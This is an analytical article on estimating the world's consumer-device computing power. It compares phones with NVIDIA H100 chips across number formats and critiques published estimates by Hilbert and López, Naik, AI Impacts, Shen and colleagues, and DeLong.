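# Estimates of the total computing power of the world's consumer devices

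## What is counted, and in which unit

The total computing power of the world's consumer devices is the number of calculations per second that all privately used phones, tablets, PCs, graphics cards, game consoles and vehicle computers could do if they all ran at full speed at once. Nobody can measure it directly, so an estimate multiplies the number of devices of each kind by a speed for that kind and adds up the products. Published results differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. The disagreement is partly about how many devices there are, but a surprisingly large part of it is about the unit, which matters even when comparing one phone with one data-center chip.

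People want a figure for all these devices together (the consumer fleet), or for computing power in general, for different reasons. Historians of information ask how fast humanity's capacity to compute has grown. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, explain the choices behind an inventory of 60 technologies between 1986 and 2007. AI forecasters track computing power because it limits how much AI developers can train and run. Governments that control chip exports need to know how much capacity a sale would transfer. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* puts the American lead after unrestricted exports of one NVIDIA chip at between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. Companies want to run AI on hardware their customers have already bought. Apple (2026) advertises its newest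 iPhone partly on the AI models the phone can run without a data center.

These questions don't all need the same unit. Hilbert and López counted millions of instructions per second (MIPS), an old measure of general-purpose processors. They said they chose it because it was the measure available for the 1980s and 1990s, and they didn't claim it was better in theory. They had to convert the ratings of supercomputers and graphics processors into MIPS. MIPS is a poor fit for questions about AI, since AI models spend most of their time multiplying large blocks of numbers.

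### The basic terms

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that need not be whole. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. A phone that sustains 2 trillion FLOP/s for a day does about 170 quadrillion FLOP. The computation used to train a model is an amount, measured in FLOP, while the capacity of a chip or a fleet of devices is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. Confusingly, manufacturers write "FLOPS" for the rate, so "TFLOPS" on a specification sheet means trillions of FLOP per second. "TOPS" means trillions of operations per second, usually on whole numbers.

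The speed on such a sheet is nearly always peak throughput, and it can come from plain multiplication with no stopwatch involved. Take the A18 Pro, the chip in Apple's iPhone 16 Pro. An unofficial database page, HMC Tech's *Apple 6-Core A18 Pro vs Apple 6-Core A19 Pro Full Specs*, lists its graphics processor with 768 arithmetic units running at 1.47 GHz. Each unit can do a multiplication and an addition per clock tick, which makes two operations:

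768 × 1.47 billion × 2 ≈ 2.26 trillion FLOP/s

That matches the database's figure exactly. The chip reaches it only if every unit always has data to process and the phone never gets hot. Sustained throughput, the rate a device keeps up on real work, is lower. Apple says a redesigned vapor chamber, a part that spreads heat away from the chip, enables up to 40 percent more sustained performance in the iPhone 18 Pro than in the previous model. The new chip presumably accounts for some of that gain, but heat was evidently slowing the older phone a fair amount.

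A modern phone or PC holds several kinds of processor, so "the speed of a phone" can mean the speed of its CPU, GPU or NPU. The CPU is general-purpose and good at long sequences of varied instructions. The GPU, designed to draw graphics, applies the same operation to many numbers at once. The NPU (neural processing unit) does little besides the arithmetic of AI models. These roles have started to overlap. The GPUs of Apple's A19 generation contain AI circuits in every core, as the company describes in *Accelerate your machine learning workloads with the M5 and A19 GPUs*, and TechSpot reports that the newer A20 Pro has them in all six CPU cores as well.

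Another factor is the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, a 16-bit number two or three, and an 8-bit number barely one. One common 8-bit format has no values between 4 and 5, so 4.54 is rounded to 5. Using fewer bits reduces computation, memory use and data movement, as NVIDIA explains to developers, and chips usually do more operations per second when each operation uses fewer bits. AI models tolerate the loss of precision well. The translation company DeepL, for example, trains and runs its language models in 8-bit.

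Training is more sensitive to numerical precision than inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data and repeatedly correcting it, while inference runs the finished model to produce output. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* describes the 16-bit format BF16 as late in its adoption cycle for training, and 8-bit training as still emerging and perhaps standard by about 2028.

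The installed base is the number of devices now in use, not the number sold. The research institute Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its estimate of the world's AI chips because, according to its *AI Chip Sales*, shipments have grown so fast that old chips barely affect the total. That seems right for data centers, but the reasoning is weaker for phones. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reaches its total by adding up five years of phone production, without subtracting the phones that are no longer in use.

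### One phone against one H100

Shen and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at Zhejiang University, want to train large language models on people's phones. They write that about 30 iPhones with A18 chips can match one H100, an NVIDIA data-center chip widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. They put the phone at 2 trillion FLOP/s and the H100 at 59.3 trillion, both at 32-bit precision, a ratio of just under 30. They then apply the ratio to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that they say was trained on 2,048 H100s, and conclude that 60,723 phones working in ideal parallel would have the same capacity.

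This holds for 32-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA lists 67 trillion FLOP/s for the SXM version of the H100, the fastest one. An older NVIDIA datasheet (2024) gives 60 trillion for the same version, and NVIDIA rates the slower PCIe card at 51 trillion. At 67 trillion, one H100 matches about 30 phones with the A18 Pro, which reaches 2.26 trillion. The ordinary iPhone 16 has the slower A18, which HMC Tech's *Apple 5-Core A18 vs Apple 6-Core A19 Pro Full Specs* lists at 1.71 trillion, so it would take about 39 of those. "Over 2 trillion" therefore fits only the Pro models, but the difference matters little here.

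AI work mostly doesn't use the circuits compared here. Most of an H100's capacity is in its Tensor Cores, which multiply blocks of low-precision numbers at once. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives their speed as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. Going from 32 bits to 16 makes the H100 about 15 times faster, but the A18 Pro's GPU gets no faster according to HMC Tech, which lists 2.26 trillion for both formats. At 16 bits, one H100 therefore equals almost 440 phones, and matching DeepSeek's chips would take roughly 900,000 phones instead of 60,723.

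In 8-bit the phone recovers, because there its NPU comes into play. Notebookcheck lists the NPU at 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 divided by 35 is about 57. (The NPU's rating is for whole numbers, so these operations aren't strictly FLOP. The H100 has the same 8-bit rating for whole numbers as for fractional ones, so the ratio doesn't change.)

| Number format | iPhone 16 Pro, trillion operations per second | H100 SXM, trillion operations per second | Phones per H100 |
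|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2.26 (GPU) | 67 | 30 |
| 16-bit | 2.26 (GPU) | 989 | 438 |
| 8-bit | 35 (NPU) | 1,979 | 57 |

These are the same two machines in every row, at peak throughput throughout, and the answer still moves by a factor of 15.

Even "32-bit" is more ambiguous than it looks in the table. NVIDIA's chips support a format called TF32, which takes in ordinary 32-bit numbers but drops some of their digits before multiplying. NVIDIA markets it as single-precision arithmetic that needs no change to a program's code. The H100 does about 495 trillion TF32 operations per second. If these are counted as 32-bit operations, one H100 equals 219 phones rather than 30.

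For inference, the last row is probably the best guide, since 8-bit inference is common and phone makers put NPUs in their chips for that job. For training, the phone does worse. The 16-bit row somewhat understates its capacity, because the NPU can work in 16-bit too. An unofficial manual, ANE Guide's *What the ANE is*, describes Apple's NPU (in the M1, an older laptop chip) as doing 16-bit work by default and doubling its rate in 8-bit. If the A18 Pro follows that pattern, its NPU manages 17.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit, and 57 phones again match one H100. But programmers can't assign training work directly to that NPU. Apple provides access only through its own software framework, Core ML, which automatically splits each job between CPU, GPU and NPU, as Hoxton Macs' *Your Mac has a hidden AI chip developers are finally unlocking it* explains. Shen and colleagues concede that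 current phone chips are built for efficient inference and not for training. For training, the number of iPhone 16 Pros needed to match one H100 is probably closer to 440 than to 30.

Newer phones narrow the gap. HMC Tech's figures for the A19 Pro, which has AI circuits in its GPU, range from 5 to 10 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the format, so 100 to 200 of these chips would match an H100. These figures are unofficial and somewhat doubtful. For the A20 Pro of September 2026, Apple promises "double the AI processing power" of the A19 Pro and 32 NPU cores, but gives no operations per second, and the core count doesn't help to estimate them. According to ANE Guide, the M1's advertised 16 NPU cores correspond to 4 in the hardware description that Apple's compiler uses.

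The worst mistake would be to compare machines using figures for different number formats. Comparing the phone's 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second with the H100's 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second makes two iPhones equal to one H100, which is absurd, although both figures are valid and come from specification sheets. Claims about progress over time can have a similar problem. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticizes "Huang's law", a popular account of how fast NVIDIA's chips improve, for treating operations in formats from 16-bit down to 4-bit as interchangeable, so that some of the apparent progress comes only from using fewer bits per number.

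### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI uses its own unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). For its chip database, it divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. "Dense" means that every multiplication counted is one the chip carries out. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower, and about 1.5 of them equal one H100e. The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

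Epoch AI measures computing power in H100s because "a million H100s" means more to most people than a number with 21 zeros, and because the H100 was the most widely used chip in 2023 and 2024. It counts 8-bit operations because it believes major labs now use 8-bit formats widely for both inference and training. This is slightly at odds with its own finding that 8-bit training is only emerging, though the leading labs may well be ahead of everybody else.

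Epoch AI argues that the choice of number format rarely matters, because a chip's peak rate usually doubles when the number of bits halves. That rule is reasonable for data-center chips but not for comparing them with phones. The H100's peak rate rises by a factor of 15 from 32-bit to 16-bit, while the iPhone GPU's stays the same.

Many consumer devices have no special 8-bit circuits. For all chips, the database's methodology, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), uses the highest rating in any format of 8 bits or more. An old graphics processor can therefore be counted at its 16-bit or 32-bit speed, while 4-bit operations, which the H100 doesn't support, can't raise a new one's score. By this rule an iPhone 16 Pro counts as 0.018 H100e because of its NPU, but it would count as only 0.0011 H100e if software could reach only the GPU. An estimate in H100e therefore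 still needs to specify which processor it counts.

Epoch AI calls the unit "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper". It doesn't account for heat or memory bandwidth, which often limits a processor's speed when it runs a large model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page describes an Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, that partly fixes this for data centers by adding memory and the links between chips to operations per second. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Operations per second are probably an even less complete measure for phones, which have slower memory than purpose-built AI chips and are connected only by Wi-Fi and the mobile network.

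The totals below are in H100e, each equal to 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. This unit is convenient for a comparison with consumer devices because, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its count of NVIDIA chips excludes gaming GPUs and the chips in self-driving cars. The data-center total therefore doesn't include the NVIDIA hardware in people's homes and cars. Where an estimate exists only in 32-bit FLOP/s, the format appears next to the number.

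Manufacturers' speed figures are not always dense. NVIDIA's table lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 3,958, not 1,979, with an asterisk. In the older datasheet, NVIDIA explains that the asterisked figure assumes "sparsity" and that the speed without it is half. Sparsity is a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero but the rating still counts them. It helps only if a developer has arranged for enough of the model's numbers to be zero. The table does list 1,979, but as the 16-bit speed with sparsity, so anyone who copies it without reading the note doubles the H100's dense 16-bit speed and gets 876 iPhones per chip.

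Phone and laptop makers' NPU ratings may be doubled in the same way. A bare "35 TOPS" doesn't show whether the figure counts skipped zeros or assumes some other favorable condition. Hoxton Macs, a computer retailer and so not the strongest source, reports that an independent developer bypassed Apple's software on the M4, a laptop and tablet chip, and measured a peak of 19 trillion operations per second on an NPU that Apple advertises at 38 trillion. The harmless explanation would be that the developer measured 16-bit operations while Apple counts 8-bit ones at twice the rate, as ANE Guide describes for the M1, but the retailer presents 19 trillion as the chip's true peak. Until this is settled, it is sensible to treat an NPU rating with no stated conditions as an upper limit and half of it as a cautious estimate. For the iPhone 16 Pro, that gives 0.009 to 0.018 H100e, or 57 to 113 phones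 per H100.

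## Published estimates and how they were made

The best-known estimate of the world's computing power dates from 2011 and is in instructions per second. Most later estimates are in 32-bit FLOP/s. All of these figures need converting before they can be compared in H100 equivalents (H100e). The prefix "exa" means 10^18, or a billion billion, and "zetta" means 10^21, a thousand times more.

Researchers have estimated the total in four ways: counting devices, projecting an old count forward, dividing hardware spending by hardware prices, and multiplying shipments by chip speeds. The results range from 6 × 10^18 to 10^24. Part of that spread is growth over time, but much of it comes from mistakes that a reader can find with simple arithmetic.

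### Counting devices

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimates that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. Hilbert and López multiplied device counts by speeds, using more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them for computing. *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012) specifies that the figure is maximum installed capacity, meaning what the machines could do if they all ran at full speed. The amount of computing they actually did was much smaller, and at least one later estimate is wrong because it confuses the two.

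Hilbert and López define a general-purpose computer as one whose user decides what it works on, which includes PCs, consoles, phones, servers, supercomputers and pocket calculators. They estimate that in 2007 PCs held 66 percent of the capacity (about 4.2 × 10^18 instructions per second), game consoles 25 percent (1.6 × 10^18), mobile phones and handheld organizers 6 percent (0.4 × 10^18), and servers and mainframes only 3 percent. The kinds of machine that people own at home therefore made up 97 percent of the total, although many of those PCs were in offices.

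The inventory also gives a second figure, which includes chips that do one fixed job inside another machine, such as signal processors in CD players and modems, microcontrollers in microwave ovens and cars, and graphics processors (GPUs), which at the time mostly drew the picture on a screen. Including these chips brings the world's capacity in 2007 to 196 × 10^18 instructions per second, about 31 times the general-purpose figure. General-purpose computers' share of the combined capacity fell from 41 percent in 1986 to 3 percent in 2007. Microcontrollers supplied most of the world's computing until the mid-1990s, when GPUs overtook them.

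Hilbert and López's estimate for specialized chips is larger than their estimate for general-purpose computers, but less reliable. They call their sample of specialized chips limited. They wanted to show that such chips together outperform general-purpose computers, and three kinds were enough to do so. Their unit, instructions per second, also fits specialized chips less well, because they had to convert GPU ratings into it.

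Neither figure is quite right for consumer devices. The 6.4 × 10^18 figure omits the graphics processors in the PCs it counts, and the 196 × 10^18 figure includes the chips in microwave ovens. The method is still sound, and its big advantage over the others is that anyone who doubts the number of consoles can replace that number and keep the rest.

Nobody seems to have updated the computing part of Hilbert and López's inventory. Hilbert's website lists later updates for storage and telecommunications, but none for computing. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021) nevertheless includes a chart of the world's computing up to 2050 that is still based on the inventory.

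### Projecting an old count forward

The obvious way to get a newer number is to take the one for 2007 and apply the growth rates. From 1986 to 2007, general-purpose capacity grew by 58 percent a year and the capacity of specialized chips by 83 percent. (The 2012 version of the inventory revised these slightly, to 61 and 86 percent.)

Vipul Naik estimated the computing power of the world's computers in 2014, in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. His "guesstimate" was that they could do 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOP/s (10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s) at full capacity, and he estimated that they were actually doing a hundredth of that. He said that nobody had vetted the notes and that running every computer at full capacity would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

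Naik doesn't show how he got the range, but the low end is easy to reconstruct. Specialized chips accounted for about 190 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and a growth rate of 83 percent means a doubling about every 14 months. Seven years hold six doublings:

190 × 10^18 × 2^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22

General-purpose computers, whose capacity doubled every 18 months, add only about 1.6 × 10^20, a negligible amount. The old trend therefore gives roughly 10^22 if it continued until 2014 and one instruction equals one FLOP.

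The high end, a hundred times higher, has a worse problem because it probably counts idle capacity twice. The 6.4 × 10^18 figure for 2007 was installed capacity, but in one place Naik describes it as computations "actually done". Anyone who reads it that way and then scales it up to full use adds the idle capacity a second time. Naik also cites a guess by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that home computers use between 0.1 and 1 percent of their capacity. At 1 percent, scaling up to full use would multiply the figure by 100, which is exactly the factor between Naik's two ranges. However, later in the same notes he uses the 6.4 × 10^18 correctly, as capacity.

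Even without the misreading, extrapolating growth of 83 percent a year soon produces implausibly large figures. At that rate, the 2007 capacity of specialized chips would grow to nearly 2 × 10^25 instructions per second by 2026, some 600 times the 8-bit capacity of all the AI chips in the world's data centers.

### Dividing spending by price

An alternative to counting devices is to multiply the money buyers spent by the performance a dollar buys. Hilbert and López mention this method, which Short and colleagues had used for company servers. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, first used it in reverse, to work out what Naik's hardware would have cost.

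The cheapest computing hardware it knew of was GPUs, at about $3 per billion FLOP/s. Naik's low end of 10^22 FLOP/s is 10^13 times a billion, so:

10^13 × $3 = $3 × 10^13 for the whole stock

$3 × 10^13 ÷ 3 years of use = $10^13 per year

$10^13 ÷ $8 × 10^13 of gross world product ≈ 13 percent

At the low end, the world would have had to spend about an eighth of its output on computing hardware each year. At the high end, all of these figures are a hundred times larger, and hardware would have cost about 13 times the world's entire output. Katja Grace (2016), writing on AI Impacts' blog, did the same check against wealth. She tripled Naik's range to allow for growth since his notes and found that between 40 and 4,000 percent of the world's wealth would have been in computers. She considered whether most hardware might be in huge projects that got it unusually cheaply, but Titan, an American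 supercomputer built from GPUs and CPUs, didn't seem to be any cheaper per operation than those components. An error in the figure for world wealth couldn't explain the result either, because the comparison with annual output gave roughly the same anomaly.

That left the hardware estimate as the source of the error, so AI Impacts made its own in *Global computing capacity*. It started with spending on hardware in 2015, which was very roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, this buys 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Hardware lasts about three years, so AI Impacts multiplied by three to get 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21. Purchases had probably been growing, and not everybody buys the cheapest hardware, so it divided the bottom of the range by four, to 7.5 × 10^19. But Hilbert and López had found 2 × 10^20 for 2007, and the world's stock of computers had surely not shrunk since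 then. AI Impacts therefore raised the bottom to their figure, which gave a final range of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the end of 2015.

The value implied by the old inventory is also believable. Computing cost about $5 per billion instructions per second in 2007, so the inventory's 2 × 10^20 instructions per second would have been worth a trillion dollars, or 1.5 percent of that year's world output.

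If both figures are right, AI Impacts' revision implies that the world's computing capacity grew by at most 25 percent a year after 2007, and perhaps not at all, compared with 61 to 86 percent a year over the previous two decades. Grace said this was odd and had no explanation for it. AI Impacts suggested that computing prices had stopped falling as fast, or that people had cut their spending.

More likely, the price was wrong. AI Impacts' two prices, $5 per billion FLOP/s in 2007 and $3 in 2015, imply that computing became only 40 percent cheaper in eight years. With spending and prices both nearly flat, the estimated stock couldn't grow much, however much the real one grew. The $3 price also looks high compared with phones sold soon after. According to Shen and colleagues, Samsung's flagship phones had graphics processors of 1.2 to 1.5 trillion FLOP/s by 2020. At $3 per billion, such a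 processor alone would have cost around $4,000.

How much does this rescue Naik? His high end is hopeless at any reasonable price. If hardware had been ten times cheaper than AI Impacts assumed, 10^24 FLOP/s would still have cost more each year than the world produced. His low end is another matter, because at a tenth of the price it would have cost about 1.3 percent of world output, and AI Impacts considers 0.3 to 1.9 percent plausible. (It would have to, since that share is little more than the spending it started from, divided by world output.)

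The revised range may not be too low, however, because the spending figure seems to cover whole computers, including screens, disks and keyboards, which would push the range up. The two errors may roughly cancel out. AI Impacts has since noted on the page that its contents "may have been inaccurate in 2015" and pointed readers to a newer analysis.

AI Impacts' newer analysis, *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), counts only GPUs and Google's TPUs, and does so more carefully. For each year since 2010, it multiplies the size of the GPU market in dollars by the 32-bit FLOP/s that a dollar bought and by the share of that year's GPUs still working. The best guess for GPUs is 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s. TPUs add less than 1 percent, bringing the total to 3.98 × 10^21, with a range from 1.41 to 7.77 × 10^21.

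The range comes from varying all three inputs together:

| Input | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU market | steady exponential growth before 2017, none from 2022 to 2023 | slow growth before 2017, fast growth after | no change from 2010 to 2017, exponential growth to 2023 |
| FLOP/s per dollar | trend for machine-learning GPUs | trend for all GPUs | trend for the best-value GPUs |
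| Lifespan | 3 years on average | 6 years on average | every GPU since 2010 still exists |

AI Impacts describes its lifespan figures as highly speculative, and its market sizes come from consulting firms that keep their methods behind a paywall. A sample of one such report suggested that its figures included the GPUs built into Apple's devices. AI Impacts warns that the total could be much too low if the figures cover only separate graphics cards. Any estimate for phones and laptops depends heavily on whether built-in GPUs were counted, because nearly all of their GPUs are of this kind.

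AI Impacts tested the result against PaLM, a language model that Google trained over 64 days. By its estimate, PaLM's training would have taken about 0.01 percent of the world's GPU and TPU capacity, which AI Impacts said "seems plausible". That share does seem plausible, but so would 0.006 or 0.03 percent, the shares at the two ends of the estimate's range, so the test can't show whether the estimate is good.

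At 32-bit precision, 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s equals about 59 million H100s at NVIDIA's current rating. If the consumer chips ran no faster at 8-bit precision than at 32-bit, they would equal only 2 million H100s at 8-bit.

### Multiplying shipments by chip speed

Shen and colleagues estimated the computing power of phones only. For each year from 2020 to 2024, they multiplied the number of phones each major brand shipped by a typical GPU speed for that brand, then added up the results. The annual totals rise from 817 exaFLOP/s for phones shipped in 2020 to 2,758 exaFLOP/s for those shipped in 2024. The five years add up to 9,278 exaFLOP/s, or about 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

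The easiest way to test such a number is to run it backwards. In the text of the paper, the average phone of 2024 has a speed of 1.38 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the year's total by it gives the number of phones:

2,758 × 10^18 ÷ 1.38 × 10^12 ≈ 2.0 billion

The paper's appendix lists 1,223 million phones shipped in 2024, not 2 billion. With that count, the published total requires an average of 2.26 trillion FLOP/s per phone, which is as fast as the iPhone 16 Pro. The averages for 2020 also differ, at 0.48 trillion in the text and 0.65 trillion when calculated from the appendix. Shen and colleagues don't explain the gap. If the lower average in the text is right, the phones shipped in 2024 total about 1,690 exaFLOP/s, nearly 40 percent less than the published figure.

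The lower average seems closer to the truth, because the appendix gives several brands the speed of their best phones. It lists all 223 million Samsung phones of 2024 at 3.38 to 3.41 trillion FLOP/s, faster than any iPhone of that year, although Samsung sells many cheap phones. Xiaomi and OPPO get between 3.38 and 4.95 trillion. These three brands made 40 percent of the phones and account for 69 percent of the computing power. If their phones were only as fast as those of the smaller brands that the appendix groups under "Others", the year's total would fall to about 1,300 exaFLOP/s. That is too low, since all three also sell fast phones, but the real total is probably closer to 1,300 or 1,700 than to 2,758.

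The choice of chips also distorts the growth. In 2022 the range of chip speeds for Samsung began at 0.49 trillion FLOP/s, so it evidently included cheap models. In 2024 it began at 3.38 trillion. Samsung shipped fewer phones in 2024 than in 2022, yet its contribution rose from 322 to 758 exaFLOP/s, which is 45 percent of the increase for the whole industry. The total looks more like an upper bound, even before subtracting phones from 2020 that are no longer used, although Shen and colleagues call it "a reliable lower bound" and say they kept their chip speeds conservative.

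The choice of unit matters most when converting the total to H100s. At Shen and colleagues' 32-bit figure of 59.3 trillion FLOP/s per H100, the phones equal about 156 million H100s. In H100e, they equal 4.7 million, assuming phones run no faster in 8-bit. The world's AI chips total 15 million H100e, so the phones have either ten times as much computing power or a third as much, depending on which figure is used. Neither figure is really right, because the 156 million leaves out the H100's Tensor Cores and the 4.7 million leaves out the phones' NPUs.

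### Rough guesses

The economist Brad DeLong made a simple estimate in 2026 in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*. He rated his own desktop computer at 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second and guessed that this was one hundred-millionth of the world's total, which makes the total 10^22 operations per second. He attributed about 4 percent of it to heavily used data centers and wrote that most of the world's computing power is now in people's pockets and on their desks.

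He offers it as a guess, and it is wrong. His world total is about 5 million H100e, a third of the computing power of AI chips alone. The 4 percent he places in busy data centers is 200,000 H100e, which is too low by a factor of at least 70. He also remembers Hilbert and López finding 10^17 operations per second for 2006, but their 2007 figure for general-purpose computers alone was 64 times that. His statement about pockets and desks may still be true, but these numbers don't support it.

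A reader's comment under AI Impacts' page estimated the total at 12 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 2021, which is a thousand times too low on the commenter's own assumptions. The commenter assumed that a personal computer does a few trillion FLOP/s and that the world has about 4 billion of them, phones included, but wrote "a few trillion" as 3 × 10^9, which is 3 billion. The correct product is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. As a cross-check, the commenter extended the pattern in a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers down to ordinary laptops. The result was three times too low for laptops, so the commenter multiplied by three, after which the cross-check matched the mistaken total.

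### The estimates side by side

| Source | Year | Scope | Unit (per second) | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | general-purpose computers | instructions | count of devices | 6.4 × 10^18 |
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | the same, plus GPUs, signal processors and microcontrollers | instructions | count of devices | 1.96 × 10^20 |
| Naik | 2014 | all computers | FLOP, format not stated | projection from 2007 | 10^22 to 10^24 |
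| AI Impacts | end of 2015 | all computers | FLOP, format not stated | spending ÷ price | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 |
| AI Impacts | early 2023 | all GPUs and TPUs | 32-bit FLOP (TPUs 16-bit) | spending × FLOP/s per dollar × share surviving | 4.0 × 10^21 (1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21) |
| Shen and colleagues | 2020 to 2024 | phones made in those years | 32-bit FLOP | shipments × chip speed | 9.3 × 10^21 |
| DeLong | 2026 | all computers | 8-bit operations | guess | 10^22 |

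The two figures for 2007 come from the same inventory and differ only in scope. The larger one includes more kinds of chip. Scope can mislead even more when people quote a figure without its definition. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* from CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, puts the computing power of all China at 135 exaFLOP/s. That is a twentieth of what Shen and colleagues find in one year's phones, but CAICT bases its general-purpose figure on servers and leaves out PCs and phones.

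DeLong's estimate of about 10^22 is for 8-bit operations on every computer in the world. Shen and colleagues' estimate is coincidentally about the same, but it is for 32-bit operations on phones.

Naik and AI Impacts estimated the same quantity less than two years apart, but their ranges do not overlap. Naik's lowest value is almost seven times AI Impacts' highest. Spending on hardware was too low for the top of Naik's range to be right. The bottom of the range is probably too high as well, because nine years later AI Impacts' best guess for all GPUs and TPUs was still only 4 × 10^21.

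The two newest serious estimates also conflict. Shen and colleagues' figures imply that phones made from 2020 to 2022 total 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. AI Impacts estimates 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s for all the world's GPUs a few months later. Both figures are for peak 32-bit throughput. If both were right, phones alone would exceed the GPU total, leaving nothing for PCs, graphics cards, consoles or data centers. The phone estimate uses flagship speeds, which explains some of the discrepancy. The rest may come from the consultants' market figures, if these leave out phone GPUs after all.

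## Counting phones, tablets, PCs and graphics cards

The errors in the published estimates come mostly from two inputs, the number of devices and the speed of a typical one. A better estimate splits the installed base of each kind of device into tiers by age or price and gives each tier its own typical speed. The speeds below are peak 16-bit throughput, because the graphics processors in phones, laptops and gaming PCs can all do 16-bit arithmetic, and because 16-bit figures, unlike plain 32-bit ones, include the AI circuits in newer graphics cards.

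Each kind of device has a low, a central and a high case. The low and high cases set every uncertain input to its low or high value, so the true figure is unlikely to be near either end. Good data exist on the number of phones, but the PC counts are rougher. The typical speeds are judgments based on the specifications of a few chips.

### Phones in use

The number of mobile subscriptions is the easiest figure to find, but it overstates the number of phones because a phone with two SIM cards counts twice. GSMA's *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026), from the trade association of mobile operators, reports 8.8 billion connections but only 5.8 billion subscribers, or about 1.5 connections per subscriber. Ericsson (2026), which makes network equipment, says people hold several subscriptions to get cheaper calls or better coverage, or to connect a laptop or tablet. Operators also take a while to delete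 inactive subscriptions from their databases.

Ericsson's figure for smartphones, 7.47 billion subscriptions at the end of 2025, has the same problem. Dividing it by the number of connections per subscriber gives a rough correction:

7.47 billion ÷ (8.8 ÷ 5.8) ≈ 4.9 billion

This assumes that smartphone owners have as many subscriptions each as everybody else, which may be slightly off. A separate count of people provides a check. According to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), 4.4 billion people went online with their own smartphone in 2024, 250 million more than the year before. The same increase in 2025 would bring the number to about 4.65 billion. Growth may have been slower, though. In 2024, 4.7 billion people used mobile internet on any device of their own, and GSMA Intelligence, the association's research arm, puts mobile internet users at 4.8 billion at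 the end of 2025.

Counting people misses second phones and smartphones whose owners never go online, but it also includes 710 million people who go online with somebody else's device. A minimum of 4.5 billion smartphones therefore seems safe, and 5.0 billion is a reasonable central figure. For the high case, *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of over 6.5 billion.

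Adding up past sales gives too many phones. The shipments that Shen and colleagues list for 2020 to 2024 come to 6.17 billion. If 5.0 billion phones are in use and makers ship about 1.23 billion a year, the average phone stays in use for only about four years:

5.0 billion ÷ 1.23 billion per year ≈ 4.1 years

A sum over five years includes phones that have since broken or been left in a drawer. A phone in a drawer may still work, but nobody can use its processor until it is charged and turned on. The sum also omits everything made before 2020, but this error is evidently smaller, since the sum is 23 percent above the central figure.

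Shen and colleagues use yet another figure, 8 billion smartphone users, to estimate how much data the world's phones hold. That is nearly everyone on Earth and 80 percent more than the GSMA's count of people who go online with their own smartphone.

Company counts of active devices include only devices that show signs of use, so they leave out those sitting unused in drawers. Apple (2026) announced in January that its installed base had passed 2.5 billion active devices, up from 2.35 billion a year earlier. That total covers Macs and other products as well as iPhones (hi-tech.ua, *Apple's 2025 financial results*, 2026). Apple shipped 1.12 billion iPhones from 2020 to 2024, according to Shen and colleagues' table. Even if all of them still worked, they would make up less than half of the 2.5 billion.

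Google's best-known figure for Android is 3 billion active devices, but it dates from 2021 and leaves out most Android phones in China, which don't use Google's app store. Adding Apple's 2.5 billion gives 5.5 billion. That total includes Macs and tablets and omits hundreds of millions of Chinese phones, so it is close to the number of smartphones in the world mostly by coincidence.

### The speed of a typical phone

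Nobody publishes a breakdown of phones in use by chip. Ericsson's breakdown of subscriptions by network generation is a usable substitute, since a 5G phone is usually newer than a 4G phone. At the end of 2025 there were 2.94 billion 5G subscriptions, 4.66 billion 4G subscriptions, and 1.2 billion subscriptions for older networks.

Dividing the 5G figure by the same 1.5 gives 1.9 billion 5G phones. If every 5G subscription has a phone to itself, there are 2.9 billion. The second assumption can hold even for phones with two SIM cards, because one may be on a 5G plan and the other on a 4G plan. Ericsson also counts a subscription as 5G only if the phone is on a 5G-enabled network, so a 5G-capable phone in a country without 5G is counted as 4G. The central case is 2.4 billion.

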